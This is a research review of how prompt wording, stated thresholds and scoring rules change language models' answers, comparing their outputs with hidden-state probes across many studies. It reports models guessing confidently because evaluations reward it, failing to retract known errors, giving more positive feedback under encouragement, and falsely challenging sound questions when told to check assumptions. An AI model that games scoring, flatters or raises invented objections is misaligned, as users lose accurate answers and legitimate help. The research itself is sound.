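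A prompt can move the threshold without any examples. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study were written by AI. For an ideal judge, this changes the log-odds that any given text is by an AI by

ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The base models' margins moved in the right direction, but only by 0.18 to 1.40. In five of the six tuned models, the margins moved too far, by 3.67 to 10.93. The ranking changed much less, and in no consistent direction.

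The words "answer correctly" don't specify that a model that says YES too often should say it less, or by how much. The model would have to infer that from its own margins or have learned during training to respond usefully to the request. Adding any words to the prompt can also shift the margins by accident. If accuracy rises after someone adds "answer correctly", the margin's AUC can show whether the model distinguishes true from false better or just says NO more often.

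### How thresholds vary between prompts and models

Accidental shifts seem to be common. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with three phrasings of the question, four pairs of answer words and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations where the answer words had a natural meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from 0, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Once the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from 0, accuracy was at chance.

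Some of that relationship is automatic, since a model whose margins are all positive can only answer YES. The stronger evidence is that, within each model, the AUC of the margin varied two to eight times less than accuracy. In these tests, rewording the prompt changed the threshold much more than the model's ability to tell valid from invalid.

This also means that a threshold fitted to one phrasing can be less accurate on another. When Villuri and colleagues transferred thresholds between phrasings, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two phrasings had similar average margins and 63% to 75% if they didn't.

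Training the base model into an assistant did not create the problem. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above 0, and the base version of Qwen3-4B had one close to 0.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how well 44 open models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters could tell helpful actions from harmful ones, separately from the models' thresholds for approving an action. They asked whether it was wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry or dangerously wet room. Larger models in a family were generally better at telling helpful actions from harmful ones, but size didn't determine the threshold. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had thresholds on opposite sides of the right one, so one approved too few actions and the other too many.

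A threshold can combine caution about acting with a preference for a particular word. To separate them, Dong and colleagues also asked the reverse question, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" Let *t* be the model's caution about acting and *b* its preference for the word "No". The original question measures t + b, and the reversed one measures t − b. If the measurements are 4 and −2, then t = 1 and b = 3, so most of the apparent caution is a preference for "No". This was true of 4 of the 16 models tested this way, while the other 12 were still too cautious after the correction.

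Evidence from larger commercial models is limited. In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four of them to identify AI-written chat messages and rate their confidence. Two of the four, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written the AI messages. Under every prompt, each model correctly labelled at most 16% of the AI-written messages. But Opus's confidence ratings ranked the messages with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, so a different threshold would have made its answers much more accurate. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34, so its ranking was backwards. These results come from the models' outputs, so they can't show whether the hidden states contained a better verdict.

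### When the ranking is backwards

Villuri and colleagues found a similar reversal when they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, telling the models to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03, which means the model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letter to each. Moving the threshold couldn't fix this, but swapping the two letters would have corrected nearly every answer. The model failed to ground the instruction, because the words in the prompt didn't link its verdict to the right letter.

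Laubrock argues that reversals also occur with ordinary answer words, and that a misplaced threshold can't explain them. One experiment used 748 pairs of true and false sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes on all six base models separated the true ones from the false ones perfectly. The models' own scores for "True" and "False" were often much worse. Laubrock reports a measure called *d′*, which converts directly to an AUC:

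| AUC of the model's own answer scores | Base model | After training on example dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.27 | about 1.00 |

Both base models also had a misplaced threshold, since they answered "False" almost every time. Correcting it would have helped OLMo somewhat, but Apertus would still have ranked most pairs the wrong way round. Its scores may have been unaffected by "not", like those of the early-layer probes that Poulis and colleagues tested. Laubrock found that a probe trained on simpler sentences made this error in both models, but didn't check whether the models' answers matched the probe's on individual sentences.

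Many models showed no reversal. The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B ranked the negated sentences perfectly, and all six tuned models had an AUC of at least 0.98. So for simple facts stated with "not", assistants of this size have little hidden information for a prompt to bring out.

On the German texts, tuning more often made the results worse. After tuning, Qwen3 8B's scores for newspaper articles had an AUC of about 0.24, while probes on such models reached about 0.97. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs had an AUC of at least 0.99, so the probes may have detected style without the model having judged who wrote the text. The large gap between the probes and the answers therefore doesn't establish that the model lost a correct judgement before answering. Laubrock also found that probes trained on newspaper articles ranked the chat messages backwards. A model that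 applied the same idea of AI writing to every text could therefore do well on one type of text and worse than chance on another.

A readout can also miss information in tasks with more than two possible answers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a task with about 50 candidates, a probe on the final layer identified the right one in 74% of the trials where the model chose a wrong one. A single threshold can't explain this result, though some of the errors might come from a constant preference for certain candidates.

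### When there is little information to recover

Villuri and colleagues built a task about an ant on a grid to test whether their comparison of probes and margins could return a null result when that was the correct result. The prompt gives a list of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and proposes a final position. Every false position is the correct endpoint of another path, so the proposed position alone doesn't indicate whether it is true or false.

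Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, so there was little information to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.59 and 0.70, so the model represented part of the answer internally, but much of that didn't reach the margin. Moving the threshold would have helped very little, unlike in the logic task.

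A model that hasn't worked out the answer may need more computation before it replies. In the logic task, allowing Qwen3-0.6B up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy to 90.2%, compared with about 81% with examples or a new threshold. The probe had reached 89.8% without any reasoning, so the extra text might have brought out a verdict the model already held, but it might equally have produced a new one. Villuri and colleagues leave this open, and the similar accuracies don't show which happened.

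### Answers in the model's own words

When a model writes its own answer, visible features of the text can predict success as well as a probe does. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions. When they graded the conclusions by matching keywords, a classifier using ten visible features had an AUC of 0.870 on new material, and the probes had 0.856. When two strong language models graded the conclusions more carefully, the features clearly beat the probes for the 4B model, by 0.947 to 0.818 under the stricter standard.

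The mundane explanation is that these models often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion. Keyword matching made the problem worse because it counted 15.7% of answers as correct, while strict marking accepted only 5.5%. A probe could also learn to predict the keywords instead of the quality of the reasoning. Even before a model began answering, four simple features of the problem, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted success better than any probe.

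The hidden states may still have contained useful information, but a probe's success in free writing is weak evidence of hidden information unless a classifier that sees only the text does clearly worse. Gekhman and colleagues' experiment on facts meets this condition, since their text classifiers did no better than chance.

Ruscio and Thompson applied the idea of a margin to factual questions with open answers. Their margin is the logit of the right answer's first token minus the logit of its strongest competitor:

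M = logit(right first token) − logit(strongest competitor)

When M is negative, the model starts its answer with the wrong token. In eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, researchers edited the final hidden state on these questions, raising its support for the right token to the level typical of the model's successes. This corrected the first token in 83% to 92% of cases, while a random edit of the same size corrected fewer than 1%. The whole answer was right in only 31% to 38% of cases, because the first token may be just the start of a name and the model still has to produce the rest.

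The edit used the right answer, so it shows that more support for that answer would have been enough, but not how to provide that support. It also doesn't show that the model already had the answer, because the edit worked just as well, and often better, when probes couldn't find the right token in earlier layers. A model answering yes/no questions may need only one shift that applies to every question, but a model answering open questions needs support for a different word each time. A general preference for accuracy can't provide that unless it changes what the model recalls.

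### The causal-direction study

*Causal Tongue-Tie* reports a gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy that doesn't shrink as models get larger. Its questions describe an imaginary world that contradicts common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer, and ask what causes what. On 80 such questions, a linear probe was right at least 96.9% of the time in every model, while the models' own Yes/No answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. The models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues saw the gap nearly close by 4 billion parameters, but if this finding holds, that doesn't happen on every task.

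The study didn't report the AUC of the output margin, so it leaves open where the information was lost. The share of Yes answers gives some clues. About half of the questions (47.5%) had Yes as the right answer:

| Model | Share of Yes answers | Average accuracy on Yes and No questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.5% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 47% |
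| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.5% | 52% |

The 1.5B model answered Yes every time, as Qwen3-0.6B did in the logic task, so its answers don't show how well its margin ranked the questions. The 7B model answered both Yes and No. If its margin had been as informative as Qwen3-0.6B's, with an AUC of 0.887 and bell-shaped scores, it should have averaged about 74% even with too many Yes answers. It averaged 51%, so a misplaced threshold probably doesn't fully explain the result. The same reasoning applies to the 0.5B and 32B models. For the 72B model, a good margin would have produced only about 57%, which is too close to the observed 52% to distinguish reliably with 80 questions.

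A logit-lens test, which feeds hidden states from earlier layers directly into the model's output stage, gave an average accuracy of 50% to 58%. The study interprets this as a sign that those states aren't yet in a form the model can turn into an answer. But this test also used a threshold of 0, so accuracy could have been low even if the scores ranked the examples well.

The study trained the probe on pairs of questions, one asking whether *c* causes *e* and the other whether *e* causes *c*. A more basic doubt is that the probe could succeed by learning the order of *c* and *e*, without detecting whether the claim was true. The study acknowledges that the labels are partly confounded with the question's format. The researchers also seem to have scored the probe on both versions of each question but the model's answer on only one. Several models' probes scored 99.4%, which is impossible on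 80 questions but fits 159 out of 160.

Stricter questions addressed the problem by separating direct causes from mere correlations and shared causes. On these questions, both the probe and the models' answers were right every time for Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B, so the gap between them disappeared where the evidence for the probe was strongest. In the one exception, Mistral wrongly answered Yes to every tersely phrased question that described only a correlation, while the probe still got them right.

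The format of the answer made a large difference too. Qwen2.5-7B got 26% of the contrary-to-common-sense questions right when asked whether one thing caused the other, but 99% when it chose between two arrows labelled A and B. The correct arrow was always A, so a preference for that letter may have helped, but the preference can't be general because the model chose A less than 40% of the time when the options were "Yes, *c* causes *e*" and "No, *c* does not cause *e*". Asking for the relationship instead of a verdict may therefore bring out information that a yes/no question doesn't.

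The study also copied the hidden state after the last layer from a commonsense question the model had answered correctly. This fixed 57% of 42 wrong answers, compared with 31% for a state copied from a random question. But the state after the last layer fully determines the next word, so the edit just made the model repeat the other question's answer and doesn't show that the model had a correct verdict of its own.

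An attempt to recalibrate Qwen2.5-7B's answers comes closest to testing whether the threshold is misplaced. Moving the threshold from a margin of 0 to about −6 separated the calibration questions perfectly. The study dismisses this as an artefact, although a misplaced threshold would produce the same result. The test questions can't settle the matter because the right answer to all of them was Yes, so any low enough threshold would have scored 100%. A fair test would measure the margin's AUC on a mix of questions whose right answers are Yes and questions whose right answers are No. The study's public release includes the Yes and No probabilities for each question, so anyone could calculate this AUC for the original 80 without rerunning the models.

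## What instructions to be accurate change in a model's answers

Adding "be accurate" to a prompt can reduce errors by leading the model to give right answers it would otherwise have missed, or to withhold wrong ones. Withholding wrong answers is useful, but it doesn't get the model to state any fact it would otherwise have left out.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on the other 40. When its user tells it to abstain if unsure, it abstains on 30 of the questions it doesn't know, but also on 6 that it does know. Another prompt might instead lead a model to correctly state 6 facts that it held but had been getting wrong.

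| | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| "Abstain if unsure" | 54 | 10 | 36 |
| Prompt that brings out 6 more facts | 66 | 34 | 0 |

The instruction to abstain cuts errors by three quarters. The model also gives fewer right answers, but the share of its answers that are right rises from 60% to 84% (54 of 64). The prompt in the last row removes far fewer errors, but it is the only one that gets the model to use information it wasn't already using. The "Professor Smith" prompt for GPT-3 worked mostly by getting the model to abstain.

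Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) measured the same trade-off in the opposite direction in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, once with no further instruction and once with a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
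|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Measured only by correct answers, the note made GPT-5-mini over a third more accurate. But the model also answered about 62% more of the questions, and only about one in eleven of those extra answers was right. It had therefore missed few correct answers through its usual caution. The note hardly affected o4-mini, which was already guessing at almost everything.

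### Telling a model to be truthful

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for errors on facts that a model could demonstrably recall. They used the base versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and two large sets of trivia-style questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question six times, and a fact counted as known only if all six answers matched the reference answer. About two thirds of TriviaQA and one third of Natural Questions met this standard.

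The researchers then asked the known questions again with various prompts in front of them. Ten "truthful" prompts gave instructions such as "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based." Ten "realistic" prompts resembled ordinary requests for help or followed standard advice on prompt writing. Ten "persona" prompts imitated particular kinds of speaker, including a nervous, apologetic user. The last kind of prompt, which contained deliberate spelling mistakes, described a student called Bob who only needs to pass a hard test and would do better to guess than to leave a blank.

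| Kind of prompt | Errors on known TriviaQA facts | Errors on known Natural Questions facts |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Realistic | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Bob's test | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

In one case, Llama first answered correctly that Greenland's national animal was the polar bear, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when given a truthful prompt with instructions to be "meticulously accurate".

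The experiment can't show that asking for the truth makes models less accurate. Every question was one the model had just answered correctly six times, so any change to the prompt could only lower the score. Simhi and colleagues left out the questions the models had got wrong, so they couldn't see whether the instruction corrected any of those. The truthful prompts also came with one worked example, while the original test had three, and the number of examples can itself affect answers. Some of the realistic prompts also asked for factual answers and told the model not to speculate, so comparing them with the truthful prompts doesn't isolate the effect of asking for the truth.

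The comparison between the truthful prompts and Bob's test is more informative, because both used a single worked example. The truthful prompts ask for complete accuracy, while Bob's test comes close to inviting the model to do badly. Yet this difference had little effect on these base models, and the error rates differed by less than 3 percentage points for each model and question set.

The wording before the question affected which facts a model got wrong. Simhi and colleagues found that, of the facts a model got wrong under at least one of two kinds of prompt, only 29% to 47% were wrong under both. Changing the wording therefore corrected some errors and introduced about as many new ones. This would be expected if the wording disturbed recall at random, with no connection to anything that separates true answers from false ones. Training a model as an assistant might create such a connection,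 but this comparison didn't include assistants.

### Emotional appeals, roles and brevity

Some users try encouragement or anger. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from 2024, on factual questions with joyful, encouraging, angry or insecure remarks added. People wrote 17 of the remarks, and the model generated 415 more.

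Encouraging remarks written by people raised accuracy the most, from 91% to 93%. Angry remarks lowered it by about a tenth of a percentage point. Patel and colleagues ran no significance tests, and even the largest gain is doubtful because accuracy without any emotional remark varied from 89% to 93% across comparisons, a range twice the size of that gain.

Encouragement may also have the drawback of making a model's feedback more positive. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini gave feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, and then judged which of two responses was more positive. When the prompt used encouraging remarks that the model had written, it judged the response to the emotional prompt more positive 61% to 73% of the time. Remarks written by people had no such consistent effect (39% to 53%). Because the same model wrote most of the remarks, produced the feedback and judged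 it, this is weak evidence about other models.

Assigning a role has a clearer effect when the role specifies which information to use. In *Intuitive or Dependent?*, Ying, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave seven models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, passages that conflicted with what the models had learned in training. They used one role to instruct the models to rely on the passage and another to instruct them to rely mainly on their own memory. The roles changed which source the models followed, though some models adapted much more readily than others. Detailed warnings about misleading passages helped models ignore false information but also led to more invalid responses.

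Telling a model "You are an expert" doesn't direct it to a source or supply a fact. It could still help if training had linked the word "expert" to more careful recall. One of the realistic prompts in *HACK* comes close to testing this by calling the model "a knowledgeable assistant" and asking for a concise, factually accurate answer without speculation. With the prompts in that set, models still made errors on 4% to 11% of known facts. But that prompt combines a role with requests for brevity and accuracy, so its results can't show the effect of any one of them.

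Asking for a brief answer could reduce accuracy if it prevents a model from working the answer out. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it, if it knew, to give just the number with no commentary. The model answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, though the word has one D. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, counts correctly by first spelling out the word. Kalai and colleagues use the example to compare the two models and didn't test DeepSeek-V3 without the request for brevity, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the error came from the wording.

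Gemini and Qwen models also recalled more facts when they could reason before answering. An instruction to "be brief" may make a model answer fewer questions correctly if it shortens that reasoning. It probably does less harm if it shortens only the final reply, because a reasoning model can still think at length first.

### Why models guess

A model may still guess when a prompt tells it to answer only if it knows. Kalai and colleagues included this instruction when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates.

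Their explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. If the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, the best the model can do is spread its probability over the 365 possible dates. This is a reasonable prediction, but sampling from it produces a single date that looks like a fact.

A birthday that appears only once in the training text is hard to learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the error rate of a well-calibrated base model is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. This limit doesn't apply to facts such as national capitals, which appear many times.

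The proof covers base models, so it doesn't explain why assistants still guess after further training. Kalai and colleagues blame this on the way developers score their models. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average, so it is better than abstaining whenever *p* is above 0. Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could still score that answer below a helpful one containing mistakes. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the ones that guess.

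Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* makes a similar comparison with a pupil who fills in every box on a multiple-choice exam. Few pupils would invent a whole essay about the cotton gin, because a tiny chance of a better mark isn't worth the embarrassment, but a model faces no such deterrent. The post also applies this reasoning to pretraining, arguing that wrong guesses aren't penalised there. This is less convincing, because pretraining penalises a model for giving too little probability to the word that actually comes next. The comparison fits the later right-or-wrong scoring much better.

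There is some direct evidence that such scoring increases guessing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, since superseded, on 20 sets of questions that included over 35,000 with no definite answer. In one question, the user asks how much of a drug to give a dog but doesn't mention the dog's weight, which the dose depends on. A model passed if it pointed out the problem, expressed uncertainty or declined to answer.

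The researchers compared versions of one family of models saved at successive stages of training. The stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers made the model less likely to abstain when it should. Two models with extra training in reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often gave a definite final answer even when their written reasoning had expressed uncertainty.

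But scoring incentives don't force every model to guess equally often. One way to compare models is to measure how often each gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining on the questions it fails to answer correctly:

guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + abstained)

In the example at the start of this section, the instruction to abstain lowered this rate from 100% to 22% (10 of 46). The rate also varies widely between models. On SimpleQA with no further instruction, it was 25% for GPT-5-mini and 97% for o4-mini.

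A low rate doesn't imply high accuracy, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. The rate also doesn't measure how many right answers a model withheld. Still, the difference shows that even models from the same developer can behave very differently.

Instructions can produce differences just as large. GPT-5-mini's guessing rate rose from 25% to 98% when the prompt told it to guess. How often a model guesses therefore depends partly on how it interprets the task, which the wording of the prompt can change. It is harder to make a model withhold exactly the answers it should.

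### Telling a model what an error costs

"Abstain if unsure" doesn't say how sure is sure enough. A student who is 60% confident should answer if mistakes are free and probably not if each one costs several marks. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold *t* in the prompt and setting the penalty to match:

- a correct answer earns 1 point;
- "I don't know" earns 0;
- a wrong answer loses L = t/(1 − t) points.

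If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, then its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above 0, which means p/(1 − p) > L. Substituting the penalty gives

p/(1 − p) > t/(1 − t)

Since x/(1 − x) increases with x, this holds exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. To maximise its score, a model should therefore answer when its confidence is greater than *t* and otherwise abstain.

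In the example with 100 questions, the model scores 60 − 40L without the instruction and 54 − 10L with it, so the penalty L determines which score is higher.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty L | Score when guessing | Score when abstaining if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 44 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −36 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3, as in the 2026 version.) Guessing scores higher only when the penalty for an error is less than a fifth of a point. In the last row, even the cautious model would score higher by never answering, because only 84% of its answers are right, and answering raises the score at that threshold only if more than 90% are.

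For the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether four leading models would follow a stated threshold. They used SimpleQA again and told the models how much credit they would get for abstaining, which creates the same incentives as a penalty for wrong answers. The table shows the models' results with no scoring information in the prompt, and how their net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) changed when the prompt included a threshold of 0.5. The percentages of wrong and missing answers follow from the published averages.

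| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Net score | Net score with scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 7 | 14 |

All four models scored 3 to 20 points higher when the prompt explained the scoring. With one exception, they also abstained more each time the threshold rose. So these models respond to a number in the prompt, which requires some link between the instruction and the chance that an answer is wrong.

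But they didn't respond strongly enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by refusing every question. A negative score means that the share of the model's answers that were right was below the threshold, so when the prompt made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, fewer than 75% of the answers were right. A model that judged its chances accurately would have done much better than 75%, since it would have answered only when its chance of being right was above the threshold.

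The models may have overestimated their chances of being right, or they may have estimated them well but not applied the threshold strictly. A further experiment suggests they could have avoided more errors. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With a threshold of 0.5 stated in the prompt, this raised the net scores by another 3 to 12 points. Disagreement between the answers was a warning sign, and stating the scoring hadn't made the models use it. However, the sign may not have existed until the models produced a second answer, which takes extra computation.

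Some errors come without this kind of warning. In *HACK*, 9% to 43% of the errors on known facts came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Tuned models made such errors too. About a fifth of the errors in the base version of Mistral had a probability of at least 0.5 on the first word of the answer, and about a fifth of those in the tuned version had a probability of at least 0.9. Simhi and colleagues also found that prompts were worse at preventing these confident errors than methods based on measured certainty or on probes. An instruction to abstain when unsure can't prevent an error if the model's only measure of doubt indicates high certainty.

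### Questions that shouldn't get a straight answer

Some questions have no answer, and the right response is to say so. *AbstentionBench* reports that models do this more often when given a carefully written system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message). Kirichenko and colleagues don't think such a prompt fixes how models reason about uncertainty, and its effect is hard to separate from a general increase in caution.

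Newer models have the same difficulty. In *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), Handler, Bedi and Shah deleted the right option from 500 medical exam questions and gave the questions to five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7. The models chose a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time. Prompts that stressed safety reduced the average from about 70% to 48%. Wording alone had a large effect, but it may also have caused part of the original problem, since a list of options implies that one is right. To judge the drawbacks of the safety prompts, one would also need to know how often they made models reject questions that still had the right option.

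The same article describes a study by Su and Cardie of ten models, including GPT-4.1. The models often recognised 60% to 80% of ambiguous questions when asked directly whether they were ambiguous, but asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time when simply given the questions. Here an instruction could make use of the models' existing ability to detect many ambiguous questions.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) shows what happens when models can't detect false assumptions well. Wagner used questions that people had asked on Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered 120 questions with a false assumption and 120 without one. With an ordinary prompt, it never explicitly challenged an assumption. Wagner then added an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering, and later repeated the test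 with Qwen2.5-7B.

| With the instruction | False assumptions challenged | Sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 78% |

The models invented problems, objecting for example that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". In a normal mix of 100 questions, about 25 would have a false assumption. At these rates, Llama would challenge about 19 of those and 43 of the 75 sound questions, so more than two thirds of its objections would be mistaken. Even when Llama did challenge a false assumption, an automated check confirmed its correction only 53% of the time.

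Wagner concludes that the instruction "moves the model's threshold, not its knowledge". Llama's results fit this well. If its tendency to object follows a bell curve of the same width for each kind of question, objection rates of 74% and 57% correspond to an AUC of about 0.63. When Wagner asked Llama directly whether each question's assumptions were sound, its answers had an AUC of 0.65. The instruction seems to have made Llama's objections reflect its limited ability to tell the two kinds of question apart, but with many false alarms. Qwen's direct judgements had an AUC of 0.64, but its objections didn't distinguish the two kinds at all.

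Asking the models to abstain when unsure would probably not have helped. Five tuned models of 2 to 14 billion parameters answered questions with false assumptions about as confidently as sound ones, and a classifier using their confidence detected the false assumptions with an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.58. In a separate test, confidence better predicted whether answers to ordinary factual questions were right, with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.84.

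A linear probe on the hidden states detected false assumptions with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that saw only the words of the question. Wagner added the instruction to check assumptions to the 35% of questions that the probe selected, and gave the rest the ordinary prompt. As a control, Wagner also tried adding the instruction to a random 35% of the questions.

| False assumptions challenged / sound questions challenged | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
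|---|---|---|
| Instruction on every question | 74% / 57% | 76% / 78% |
| Instruction on a random 35% | 26% / 20% | 27% / 27% |
| Instruction on the 35% chosen by the probe | 42% / 14% | 41% / 16% |

When the probe chose, both models challenged far fewer sound questions but missed more than half of the false assumptions. In the normal mix of questions, about half of Llama's objections would be justified, up from less than a third. The hidden states therefore held information about false assumptions that the instruction alone hadn't made the models use. As in the earlier comparisons, though, the probe had the advantage of being trained on labelled questions.

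## Asking a model whether its own answer is true

An instruction to be accurate has to take effect while the model is answering. People can also ask the model afterward whether its answer is true. This self-evaluation can reveal information that the answer missed, as Gemma-2-9B's scores for the Volvo B58 showed.

### Two measures of what a model knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested two measures on Anthropic base models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters:

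- P(True), the judging score that Gekhman and colleagues later used, is the probability a model gives to a proposed answer being correct. Here the model mostly judged its own sampled answers.
- P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's estimate of the chance that it will answer a question correctly. It doesn't refer to any particular answer, so the model can produce it before answering.

P(True) requires only a prompt, but P(IK) required extra training. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, graded them, and fine-tuned the model to predict from the question whether an answer would be right. However, correct answers can overstate what a model knows. For example, a model asked for a composite number up to 100 would be right about three quarters of the time by picking a number at random.

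Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty examples largely fixed the calibration but improved the AUC less. Similarly, examples mostly moved the threshold for Qwen3-0.6B in the logic task.

Larger models were better at judging their own answers. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were much more accurate than answers in general, and this gap grew with model size. But models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. Whatever leads a model to make a mistake may also lead it to judge that mistake true.

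Showing a model five of its own answers before asking whether one of them was right also helped, mostly on questions with short answers. One prompt listed Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each, then asked whether James Monroe was the third US president. Such a list suggests alternatives, but it also shows how often the model gave each one, so some of the gain may come from favouring the most common answer.

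An assistant trained on human preferences looked very poorly calibrated in a brief test. Dividing the logits by 2.5 before applying softmax largely fixed this. With two options, the division turns a confidence of 99% into about 86% and doesn't change which option ranks first. The training had apparently distorted the model's confidence more than its choice of answers.

P(IK) transferred unevenly to new kinds of question. These are the AUCs for the 52-billion-parameter model:

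| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model's estimated chance of answering correctly was 18%. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although P(IK) training had included only questions without accompanying text.

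Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflected more than question difficulty by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on questions that only A got right and 0.41 on questions that only B got right. B's averages were 0.48 on the questions that only B got right and 0.41 on those that only A got right. Each model therefore had some information about its own abilities, but not much. Ashuach and colleagues later found the same with probes.

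Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't separate what a model represents as true from what it predicts people would say.

Later work, including Kapoor and colleagues' experiment with graded answers, supports the finding that training matters. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes earlier research that fine-tuned GPT-3 to state calibrated confidence in words, with moderate success on new kinds of question.

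### Why models rarely take back a wrong answer

Models normally evaluate their own answers only when asked. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) tested whether models withdraw wrong answers unprompted, a behavior the paper calls retraction. Withdrawing a wrong answer counts as retraction even if the model doesn't then give the right one.

They built the test in four steps:

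1. Ask a model a question that often leads to errors, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" or "Name a child of Joe Jackson", and sample its answers.
2. Ask the model separately about each answer. If it said "Hillary Clinton", ask where she was born and what her profession is.
3. Keep a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradict the original question. If it says that Clinton was born in Chicago, it has the information needed to recognise the mistake.
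4. Put the answer back after the original question and let the model continue writing. A larger model then judges whether it retracts.

The three tuned models retracted few of these errors:

| Wrong answers retracted | Questions about birthplace and profession | Questions about celebrities' children |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13% | 1.5% |

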